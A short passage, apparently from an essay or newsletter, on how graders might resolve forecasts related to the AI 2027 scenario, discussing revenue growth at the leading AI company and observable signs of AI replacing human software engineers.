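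Revenue is easier to measure than any of these, and the AI Futures Project expects the leading company's revenue to keep growing five- to sevenfold a year for now. But at least one sceptical commenter on Second Thoughts says revenue growth has nothing to do with the accuracy of AI 2027, so growth at that rate wouldn't persuade everyone it should.

The third claim is closest to what people disagree about, but it is defined by which a company would choose if it had to pick between its human engineers and its AI. Graders will need to agree before the deadline on something they can observe instead, such as whether the company still hires people to write and check software, and whether its work slows down when those people are away.
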